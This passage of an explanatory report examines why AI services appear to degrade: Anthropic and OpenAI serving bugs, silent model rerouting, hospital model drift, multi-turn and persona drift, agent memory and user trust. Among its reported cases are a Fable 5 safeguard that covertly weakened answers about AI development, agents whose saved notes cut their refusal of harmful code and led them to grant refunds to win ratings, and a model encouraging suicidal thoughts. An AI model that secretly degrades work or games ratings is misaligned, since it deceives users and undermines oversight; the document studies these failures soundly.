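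The news site The Decoder reported that developers were by then widely sharing examples of bad answers, and that some suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or quietly swapping the model. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check the denial, although its account of the bugs is unusually detailed. The users were right that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits users' reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

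Anthropic promised tests that better separate working from broken set-ups, and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an engineer who thought Anthropic's response relied too heavily on evaluating the model's answers. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. His criticism fits the third bug well, because a test that compared the approximate search with an exact one, over many batch sizes, could have exposed the missing token without evaluating any of Claude's answers.

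### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic had to explain another period of complaints. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble this time to the software between the user and the servers that run the models. The servers were working properly, and customers who called the models directly through the developer interface (API) saw no change.

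| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | Cheaper, faster resumption of old sessions | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| Length limits in the system prompt | Shorter output from the new Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 to 20 April |

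The first two overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. They also affected different groups of users, so the combined effect looked like a general decline.

The second change involved a cache. While a session is active, the server keeps the text it has already processed, so each new message takes less computation. After a long break the cache is gone, and the server has to process the whole history again. Anthropic planned to shorten the history at that point by deleting the model's older reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made the earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Each deletion also made the cache useless, and Anthropic believes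 this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition that tests are unlikely to include unless someone thinks of it. Anthropic's staff use the product themselves, but two unrelated experiments made the problem harder for engineers to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those where engineers tried the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

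The length limits in the prompt were 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested them for several weeks and saw no decline. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each only during the investigation, when they also used a wider set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops of that size are easy to miss. If a score falls from 80% to 77%, and each figure comes from a separate set of 300 questions, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4 points.

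The lower effort setting was different, because it was deliberate and Anthropic announced it, with a message in the product explaining the reason. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the Claude Code changes as rolled out "quietly", which is unfair to this one. When users complained, Anthropic added a start-up notice and a visible control for changing the setting, yet most people stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the speed. Others may have dismissed the message, or not connected it with the poor answers they got a week later. Announcing a change can therefore have little effect on what users do.

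Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its tests, however, had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. Both statements can be true, since the model was the same and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. But a customer who had checked Claude Code at high effort now had results for a setting that was no longer the default.

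The bug, by contrast, was a change that Anthropic did not know about. Even if a rule had required providers to announce changes, Anthropic could at most have announced that it was handling old sessions more efficiently, and users would not have learned about the deletions.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each affected model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It would release changes that might make the product less capable gradually, after a longer trial period. The September 2025 remedies had focused on the model servers, but these failures occurred in the software layer outside them.

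### A search that found no single cause

OpenAI had dealt with similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. According to Tibo, a team worked on nothing else for a week and found several small problems, including the older hardware and the effects of compaction, but no large fault that would explain a steady decline. A bug in the software that forces answers into a required format had also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

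Many suspected causes turned out to be harmless. Two months of prompt changes had not made the results worse, and neither had two stray line breaks that a software change had added to every request. Changes around a model do not always affect its behaviour, and someone has to run tests to find out whether they have.

The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on or off for particular users, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so nobody could have tested them all. During the investigation, every OpenAI employee used the same set-up as the public. Anthropic partly adopted this remedy the following spring.

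Not every incident gets such an explanation. In May 2026, OpenAI's head of Codex said the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, from the news aggregator AI Scroll, notes that no account of the two issues followed.

### One name, more than one model

Providers sometimes deliberately give certain requests a weaker answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, as did attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, but specialists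 may be affected much more often. Anthropic reports in the document it published with the two models that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filters caught so many of them.

In its apps, Anthropic shows a notice when this happens and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code for a successful response, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could process the block as a normal answer.

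These labels help anyone keeping a track record. The accounts office could count only the answers that Fable wrote, and test Opus separately. Rentier Digital, a personal blog and so a weak source, describes an outside benchmark that counted rerouted tasks in Fable's score. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and then restored it, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the twelve tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. The fall shows how often the filter sent tasks to Opus, but not how well either model debugs.

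One of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when the system detected work on building advanced AI models. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and some called it sabotage. A developer of software for training AI models might have encountered it far more often than that average suggests, and would have had no way of knowing which answers had been weakened.

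Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In the explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic said it could release one quickly with few false alarms. That is a real engineering advantage, but hiding the safeguard made every answer in the field suspect. Fable 5.2 still uses the visible system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5.

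OpenAI had also started rerouting requests before it told users which ones. In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies read differently. The head of ChatGPT then explained that the company was testing a system that moved individual sensitive or emotional messages to another model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that one user's tests suggested harmless personal messages often triggered the switch too. Later, the note "Used GPT-5" appeared under some rerouted replies, according to a post in OpenAI's forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

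In a similar case in February 2026, a subscriber using GPT-5.3-Codex whose sessions had suddenly slowed checked the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, according to the forum post *Ask HN* (2026). The subscriber suspected that OpenAI's cybersecurity checks had caused the switch. The thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows that OpenAI had warned that its monitoring might affect legitimate security work, but was still only planning notices inside Codex. OpenAI handles suspicious traffic more openly on the API, where it may withdraw access to the model and return an error code that names the policy.

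Providers can also point an old name at a new model. In May 2025 Google announced that the endpoint for its 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro now led to the 6 May version, though its name still carried the March date, and that developers need not do anything to get the improvement. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported that the redirection had worked at first and then apparently stopped. Google later redirected the May version as well, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. These were previews, which customers should expect to change, and Google had announced the first move. But a program that used the old name would have kept running without an error, so a company could easily have missed the announcement. Developers could check the model name returned with each answer, which was also how the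 Codex subscriber found out, but that name would not have revealed a new system prompt or a compiler bug.

### Why providers keep changing a live service

Providers can change a filter or a route much faster than they can retrain a model, which matters when people find a way to get dangerous help from a chatbot or when it responds badly to someone in distress. OpenAI (2025) writes that moving conversations with signs of acute distress to other models helps ChatGPT to de-escalate them and to point people to crisis services. Filters also need correcting when they block too much. Anthropic changed Fable's biology filter on 6 August 2026 to reduce false alarms, first on its own platforms and later on those of its cloud partners. For a while, customers using the same model could get different results depending on where they bought access.

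Better answers often cost more and take longer to produce. GPT-5's router raised the share of free users who used a reasoning model from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Reasoning models cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. The Decoder recounts that a source told reporters the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and those on its cheapest plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI published the change in its release notes, but a free user who had never opened them would only have noticed quicker and perhaps shallower answers to hard questions.

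Limited computing capacity can also lead providers to change how they serve a model. A provider short of chips may use several kinds, although each needs its own software and can have its own bugs. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted by InfoQ wondered whether that flexibility was worth the trouble it had caused Anthropic. Providers can also ration their best models. Until September 2026, ChatGPT moved paying users to a smaller model when they reached a daily limit on voice conversations. OpenAI then ended this practice for its Plus and Pro plans. Without a label, a user who gets a weaker answer cannot tell whether a filter flagged the request, a quota ran out or a router classified the question as easy. The user therefore doesn't know whether to reword the request, wait until the next day or select the stronger model manually.

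## Drift without an update: changing inputs, long conversations and stored memory

Even if a provider froze its whole serving stack, the accounts office could still see the model's performance decline. Suppliers change their invoices, clerks hold longer conversations with the model than anyone tested, and an agent that keeps notes on past invoices reads those notes before processing the next one.

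### When the inputs or the right answers change

Suppose the model reads 99% of printed invoices correctly but only 90% of photographed ones. When the office runs its tests, 90% of its invoices are printed, so the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%. A year later half of them arrive as phone photographs, and accuracy is 94.5%. The model is no worse at either kind, yet the office gets nearly three times as many errors. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.)

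Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. The model might also assign each invoice a tax rate and be right 98% of the time. The government then raises the rate on catering, which accounts for 5% of the invoices. The model had been getting all of those right and now gets them all wrong, so accuracy falls to 93%, although the invoices look the same as before. Covariate shift changes P(*x*), the distribution of inputs, while concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*), the distribution of right answers given the input. A program that monitored only the inputs would detect the photographs but miss the tax change.

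Papers use these terms loosely. For instance, *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* also uses "data drift" for changes in how common each outcome is, which can matter a great deal in hospitals.

### Hospital models that nobody changed

Hospitals have used small predictive models for years and eventually learn what happened to each patient, so they can measure a decline in a model's performance better than most users of AI can.

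The best-known example is weak evidence of decline. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, lists it among evaluations that found poor performance in routine use despite wide adoption. But an external validation compares a model's results in a new place with its developer's results, not one hospital's results over time, so the model may never have worked well there. Vela and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring ageing by training models on historical data from several industries and testing them on progressively later data. Quality usually fell, but these models were not in use, so the results don't show how often deployed systems decline or how soon anyone notices.

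In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) used to rank more than 5 million veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. They applied the original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to each year's records up to 2020. Of the 10% of veterans ranked at highest risk, 18.3% had one of these outcomes after the 2016 scoring, compared with 14.3% after the 2020 scoring. The researchers estimate that this drop meant 18,288 more false alarms.

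Nearly all of the fall occurred because the outcomes became less common. The score is a ranking, so it always puts about 10% of veterans in the top group. Over the period, the share of all veterans with one of the outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The top group contained about 48% of those veterans in both years, and 48% of 3.0% is 1.4% of all veterans, or about 14% of the top group. So the model ranked veterans about as well as before, but a nurse who acted on a high score was wrong more often. The pandemic may also have kept some veterans from going to hospital.

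There was no significant decline between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The paper appeared more than four years after the last outcomes in its data and does not report when the VA noticed the change.

Kopanitsa followed four hospital systems for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models or their thresholds. The study distinguishes ranking from calibration. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the outcome. If all of a well-calibrated model's risk estimates were doubled, it would still rank patients equally well but would no longer be well calibrated.

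For one of the four, a sepsis model, AUROC was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when the estimates are too extreme, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. Anyone checking only AUROC would have seen almost no decline in the first six months. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. This is a correlation from a single organisation, but it suggests that missing inputs could be a warning sign that is easy to monitor. A hospital can count them immediately, whereas it takes 3 to 14 days to confirm sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm some diagnoses.

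Ranking can even improve while a forecast gets worse. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, fitted a model to two years of emergency visits at a hospital in Western Australia, then simulated using it unchanged from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 on the original data. But its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was wrong by 7.4 beds a day on average, having been almost exact on the original data. (A model usually does best on the data used to fit it, so part of that gap is not drift.)

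Some models' performance declines slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found that a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. Training on 2017 data raised this only to 0.88. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the older model's risk estimates could still have been off.

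### What retraining cures and what it risks

The usual remedy for shift is to retrain the model on recent data. In the Australian simulation, retraining every six months cut the average bed error to about 4 and raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. The gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The share of actual admissions that the model identified fell from 65.6% to 64.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. But a retrained model is a new version, so it can make negative flips, which Williams and colleagues did not count.

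Retraining every three months had no measurable benefit over retraining every six, and it would have given staff twice as many new versions to get used to, each with its own mistakes. Retraining can also lag behind events. Each retraining used all the data collected so far, so a recent change had little influence, and the bed error still grew over the years.

Recalibration is a gentler option that rescales a model's risk estimates but usually keeps patients in the same order. Kolla and colleagues recommend it for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. It would do little to improve the veterans' score, which depends only on the order.

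A useful model can also spoil the data used to train its replacement. If doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcome, the patients it flagged look low-risk in the records, as the asthma patients did in the pneumonia network's training data. Kopanitsa warns of this kind of feedback.

### Getting lost in a conversation

Each request to a chatbot normally includes the conversation so far, with the model's own earlier answers, so a question asked in the tenth message is a different input from the same question asked in the first.

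*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform when a user gives the details of a task gradually. The researchers split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and school arithmetic into pieces. In one, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and mentioned only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message, models kept about 95% of their performance, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

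The models could often still do the tasks, but much less dependably. Across ten runs of each conversation, the 90th-percentile score, close to a model's best run, fell by 16%, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4o's gap was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 points when the instruction came in one message.

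Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses. The models also neglected information from the middle of the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports part of this account, because deleting a model's earlier replies from the conversation restored some of the lost performance on arithmetic problems. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues object to calling the models unreliable, arguing that they keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that mistakes a half-finished request for a complete one will answer too early.

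Repeating information helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it came in pieces. Its score rose to 65.3 when every message repeated all the earlier pieces, and to 76.6 when a last message restated everything, but nobody can tell in advance which message of a real conversation will be the last. Training may do more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to wait for the details before answering, and its accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that giving models a search tool to look up documents improved answers but did not remove the drop, and that one model's 5.1-point lead over another on complete questions disappeared in conversation.

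Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. That was early in 2026, so the newest models may do better. The researchers advise asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting a new chat with that summary. For example, a clerk who mentions halfway through a conversation that the totals should exclude tax could ask for a summary that includes this instruction and start again from there.

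### Instructions and character that fade

Models can also become less likely to follow a clear instruction as a conversation continues. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave models one rule about the form of their answers and then asked 50 everyday questions. Between the first answer and the last, the share of answers that followed the rule fell by 26% on average across 11 models, and by no more than 12% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When conversations became too long for a model, the software dropped part of the history, which may have included the rule. Replacing the rule with a new one returned compliance to its starting level, but it then fell faster.

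*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that conversation length had no detectable effect on how well models followed rules in conversations of 4 to 10 turns. Models broke early rules no more often than recent ones, and the number of rules mattered far more. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in only 48.4% of tasks. These conversations were much shorter than those in *SEQUOR*. The researchers also used strong models to write the earlier turns in advance and scored only the last answer, so the tested model could not be misled by its own earlier mistakes.

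A clerk can't check for this problem by asking the model to repeat the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model may recall a rule correctly and still break it.

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots keep their character during a conversation. They found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, talked to each other. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises their proposed explanation, that the system prompt has less and less influence as the conversation gets longer.

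In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that drift also depends on the topic of conversation. In the internal activity of three open models, they identified a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, such as ghosts and prophets. They tracked the models' position along it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing code or editing text, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well but hardly predicted how far it had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the models were mostly reacting to the latest message rather than drifting steadily. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer harmful requests. In one conversation, Llama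 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's thoughts of suicide.

Their remedy is to limit how far the activity can move. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer and *v* is the assistant direction, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. Above *τ* nothing changes, and below it the formula pushes the activity back up. This cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. Only someone who can alter the model's internal activity can use it, which rules out customers of hosted models.

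Evidence from real work is more mixed. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. They copied each session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model might reply that it has no preferences after filler, but name Python after a real session. On one session tested with 23 models, 17 moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale.

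The change was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and did not grow after that. Compaction did not undo it, but a reminder of about 78 tokens did, and other short insertions sometimes worked as well. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which model scores the answers, and across all 57 sessions the scoring models did not even agree on its direction. Naming a favourite language is harmless in itself, but some older Claude models also began adding explanations when asked for only a single command, which could break a program that runs the output.

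Drift can also go in the opposite direction, with a model losing the character a company assigned to it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over long dialogues, models told to play a role behaved more like they do without one, and became safer.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

Starting a new chat clears the conversation, but some agents keep notes between sessions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a typical design, in which an agent saves records of successful tasks and retrieves the most similar ones when a new task arrives. The weights stay the same, but the model receives different text before it acts.

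Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how far this can change behaviour. They had a programming agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save notes on the strategies it had learned. The share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, although nobody had put anything harmful in the notes. The researchers suspect that agents reuse methods that succeeded before without considering whether those methods fit the new case.

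The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the timing of the change is clearer than its size. In a larger test, the researchers wrote the agents' memories of past experiences to point to a tempting shortcut. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot, because reassurance had worked before. These memories were designed to mislead, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

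Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate for harmful code from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. The same instruction cut the rate of bad decisions from 71.8% to 51.4% in the tests with a tempting shortcut.

Agents can also change their own tools and procedures. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks. A tool made for the first task could be reused for the second, where security mattered more. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved a security flaw, either in the tool or in how the agent used it. Another agent improved its programming results by writing three solutions and choosing the best, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

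*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends treating every change an agent keeps as a new version and retesting the agent. An invoice agent that saved a note after each invoice would need retesting every few minutes. The accounts office could instead let notes collect in a separate file, have a clerk review them once a month, and test the agent with the approved notes before putting them into use.

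## How users' trust responds when a system changes

The clerks at the accounts office also keep track of where the system fails, mostly from memory. For example, they know to check one supplier's handwritten credit notes and let nearly everything else through. Researchers call this a mental model, meaning a person's idea of what a system can do and where it fails. A good mental model saves the clerks most of the checking, but an update to the system can suddenly make it wrong.

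### Learning where a system fails

Bansal and colleagues describe a mental model as a rule that sorts inputs by whether the user trusts the system's answer. People form the rule from limited experience, so it is never perfect. They learn it more easily when the system's errors depend on only a few features, and when the system always fails on the same kind of input.

To study how an update affects this knowledge, the researchers built a web game in which a player on an assembly line decides whether each object is defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. The players were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so players could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

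For each object, a player could accept Marvin's recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, to imitate work where mistakes have serious consequences. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, a player had to learn from the results which objects Marvin got wrong, such as every object that was both blue and square.

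Each game had 150 rounds. At the 75th, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time, and the players fell into three groups:

- For one group, the errors still followed the same pattern.
- For another, the update was compatible: Marvin made no new errors and stopped making some old ones, so it might now fail only on small blue squares.
- For the last group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

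Compatible updates improved the players' scores. After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their scores dropped at the update and later levelled off again.

A better assistant can do this because of how the payments work. In the worst case, all of the new Marvin's mistakes fall on objects that the player has learned to accept. Average earnings per object would then be as follows.

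| What the player does | Old Marvin (80% right) | New Marvin (85% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Computes everything | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| Accepts everything | 0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Follows the old pattern of errors | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Follows the new pattern of errors | – | 3.4 cents |

A player gains 0.2 cents per object from the update after fully relearning the pattern, but loses 3.0 cents per object while still following the old one. Each object judged by the old pattern therefore cancels the gain on fifteen judged by the new one, so the update pays off only if people relearn quickly or use the new version for a long time.

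The game is artificial, and its four-to-one penalty for misplaced trust is unusually harsh. Players also could not judge an object for themselves, whereas a clerk may notice that a total looks absurd. But the game made relearning easy in one respect, because players saw the result after every object. The accounts office may not hear about a wrong total until a supplier complains, and by then the provider may have updated the model again.

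### Knowledge that users have written down

People who work with programming agents write some of their mental model of the agent into files. They save reusable instructions for particular jobs, called "skills", and keep standing instructions for each project in a file called AGENTS.md. Much of this text is meant to compensate for the weaknesses of the model they were using when they wrote it.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some of these instructions began to do harm. Tibo, the head of Codex, said that some skills written for earlier models were triggering too often with Astra or preventing it from checking its own work, according to 财闻's Chinese news report *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions, AGENTS.md files and prompts so that they don't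 fill the model's context with unnecessary text. Developers can search and edit written instructions, but a habit, such as a clerk's not checking printed invoices, is harder to find.

Experienced users can become beginners again when a model changes. The programmer Armin Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra manage its own work on a large experiment, a version of the Python language with different rules for variables and threads. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but nothing of value. Ronacher saw behaviour that GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier OpenAI models had not shown, and then met the same problems in ordinary programming. Schmalbach (2026), in *My First Week With GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model very good and better than Sol, but went back to the older GPT-5.5 after a week. These are only two people's impressions, but they fit the game's result, since a person may do better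 with a weaker tool whose behaviour they know.

### How trust falls and recovers

Most experiments on the timing of failures use simple simulated machines, so they are only a rough guide to how people respond to a language model. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. Depending on its colour, the agent reported all, half or a fifth of the circles it had found, and people rated their trust in it after each of 63 rounds. The agent's ability varied within each block of 21 rounds for one group and stayed the same throughout a block for the other.

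A statistical model predicted the next rating moderately better when it included earlier rounds, so trust seems to have depended on the order of the rounds as well as on the current agent. The model worked best for the group whose agents kept changing in ability. The researchers suggest that people may give extra weight to what happened most recently. If so, a user who gets two bad answers in a row may lose more trust than one who gets the same two answers a month apart.

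Dekarske and colleagues also describe a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant with a pump that sometimes failed. Lee and Moray modelled trust roughly as

trust now = *φ* × trust before + effect of performance + effect of faults

where *φ* is the share of trust that carries over from one run to the next. Suppose *φ* is 0.8 and a fault takes 2 points off a ten-point rating. If the plant then works perfectly, the rating is still 1.6 points lower after the next run and about 0.7 points lower after five. On this account, fixing the machine does not restore trust at once, and neither does breaking it destroy trust at once. The same delay that makes users slow to forgive a repaired system makes them slow to doubt a damaged one.

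People also differ a good deal in how their trust changes. Dekarske and colleagues summarise work by other researchers, who sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who adjust steadily to the evidence, "oscillators" and "disbelievers". A provider that repairs a fault will therefore win some users back sooner than others, whatever it does. When Anthropic explained the Claude Code failures in April 2026, it also reset usage limits for all subscribers. This may improve users' mood, but it gives them no information about how well the tool works now.

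Users can also come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a long time. Mehrotra and colleagues report that early studies of computerised decision aids found people following clearly wrong or irrelevant advice, which researchers called automation bias or automation-induced complacency. In their work on human operators, Knee and Schryver attributed part of the problem to systems performing consistently and reliably on tasks that the operator did not fully understand, which could lead to "blind reliance".

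Success also makes a failure harder to notice, because users check less. If the office, after a good year, checks only 10 of its 1,000 invoices a month and an update raises the error rate to 5%, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be right. About 50 wrong totals will go through that month, and the clerk will most likely trust the system as much as before.

### Whether it helps to tell people

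Experiments on telling people how reliable a system is have had mixed results, so announcing a change may not be a dependable remedy. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than those who did not.

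The content of the announcement probably matters more than whether one is made. Telling Marvin's players that its accuracy had risen to 85% would have been true but nearly useless, because the figure does not identify the new mistakes. A player who responded by accepting everything would earn 1.0 cent per object in the worst case above, while one who learned that Marvin now failed on large red objects could immediately earn 3.4 cents.

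Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the Marvin research, recommends explaining how a model has changed when making the update compatible would reduce accuracy too much. This is sensible for a classifier with a few kinds of input, but the provider of a general chatbot often doesn't know which of its customers' tasks have got worse, so it can't tell them. Persuasive explanations are also risky, because in the 2021 experiment with law-school questions they made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Users may leave a new default unchanged even when it is announced, as happened when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting.

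### What complaints are worth as evidence

Users who feel that a system has got worse usually say so online long before anyone publishes a measurement. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems, so for several weeks users' impressions were a better guide than the company's tests. After the company traced the problems to a default setting, a bug and a prompt, Willison (2026) observed that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

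The Codex complaints of October 2025 were more mixed. Users reported that tasks were taking much longer, yet Tibo found that the service's response times had improved. The slowdown was real in some sessions, where the model was retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits. Users had also been connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests favoured simple set-ups, so some of the decline may have come from the users' own configurations.

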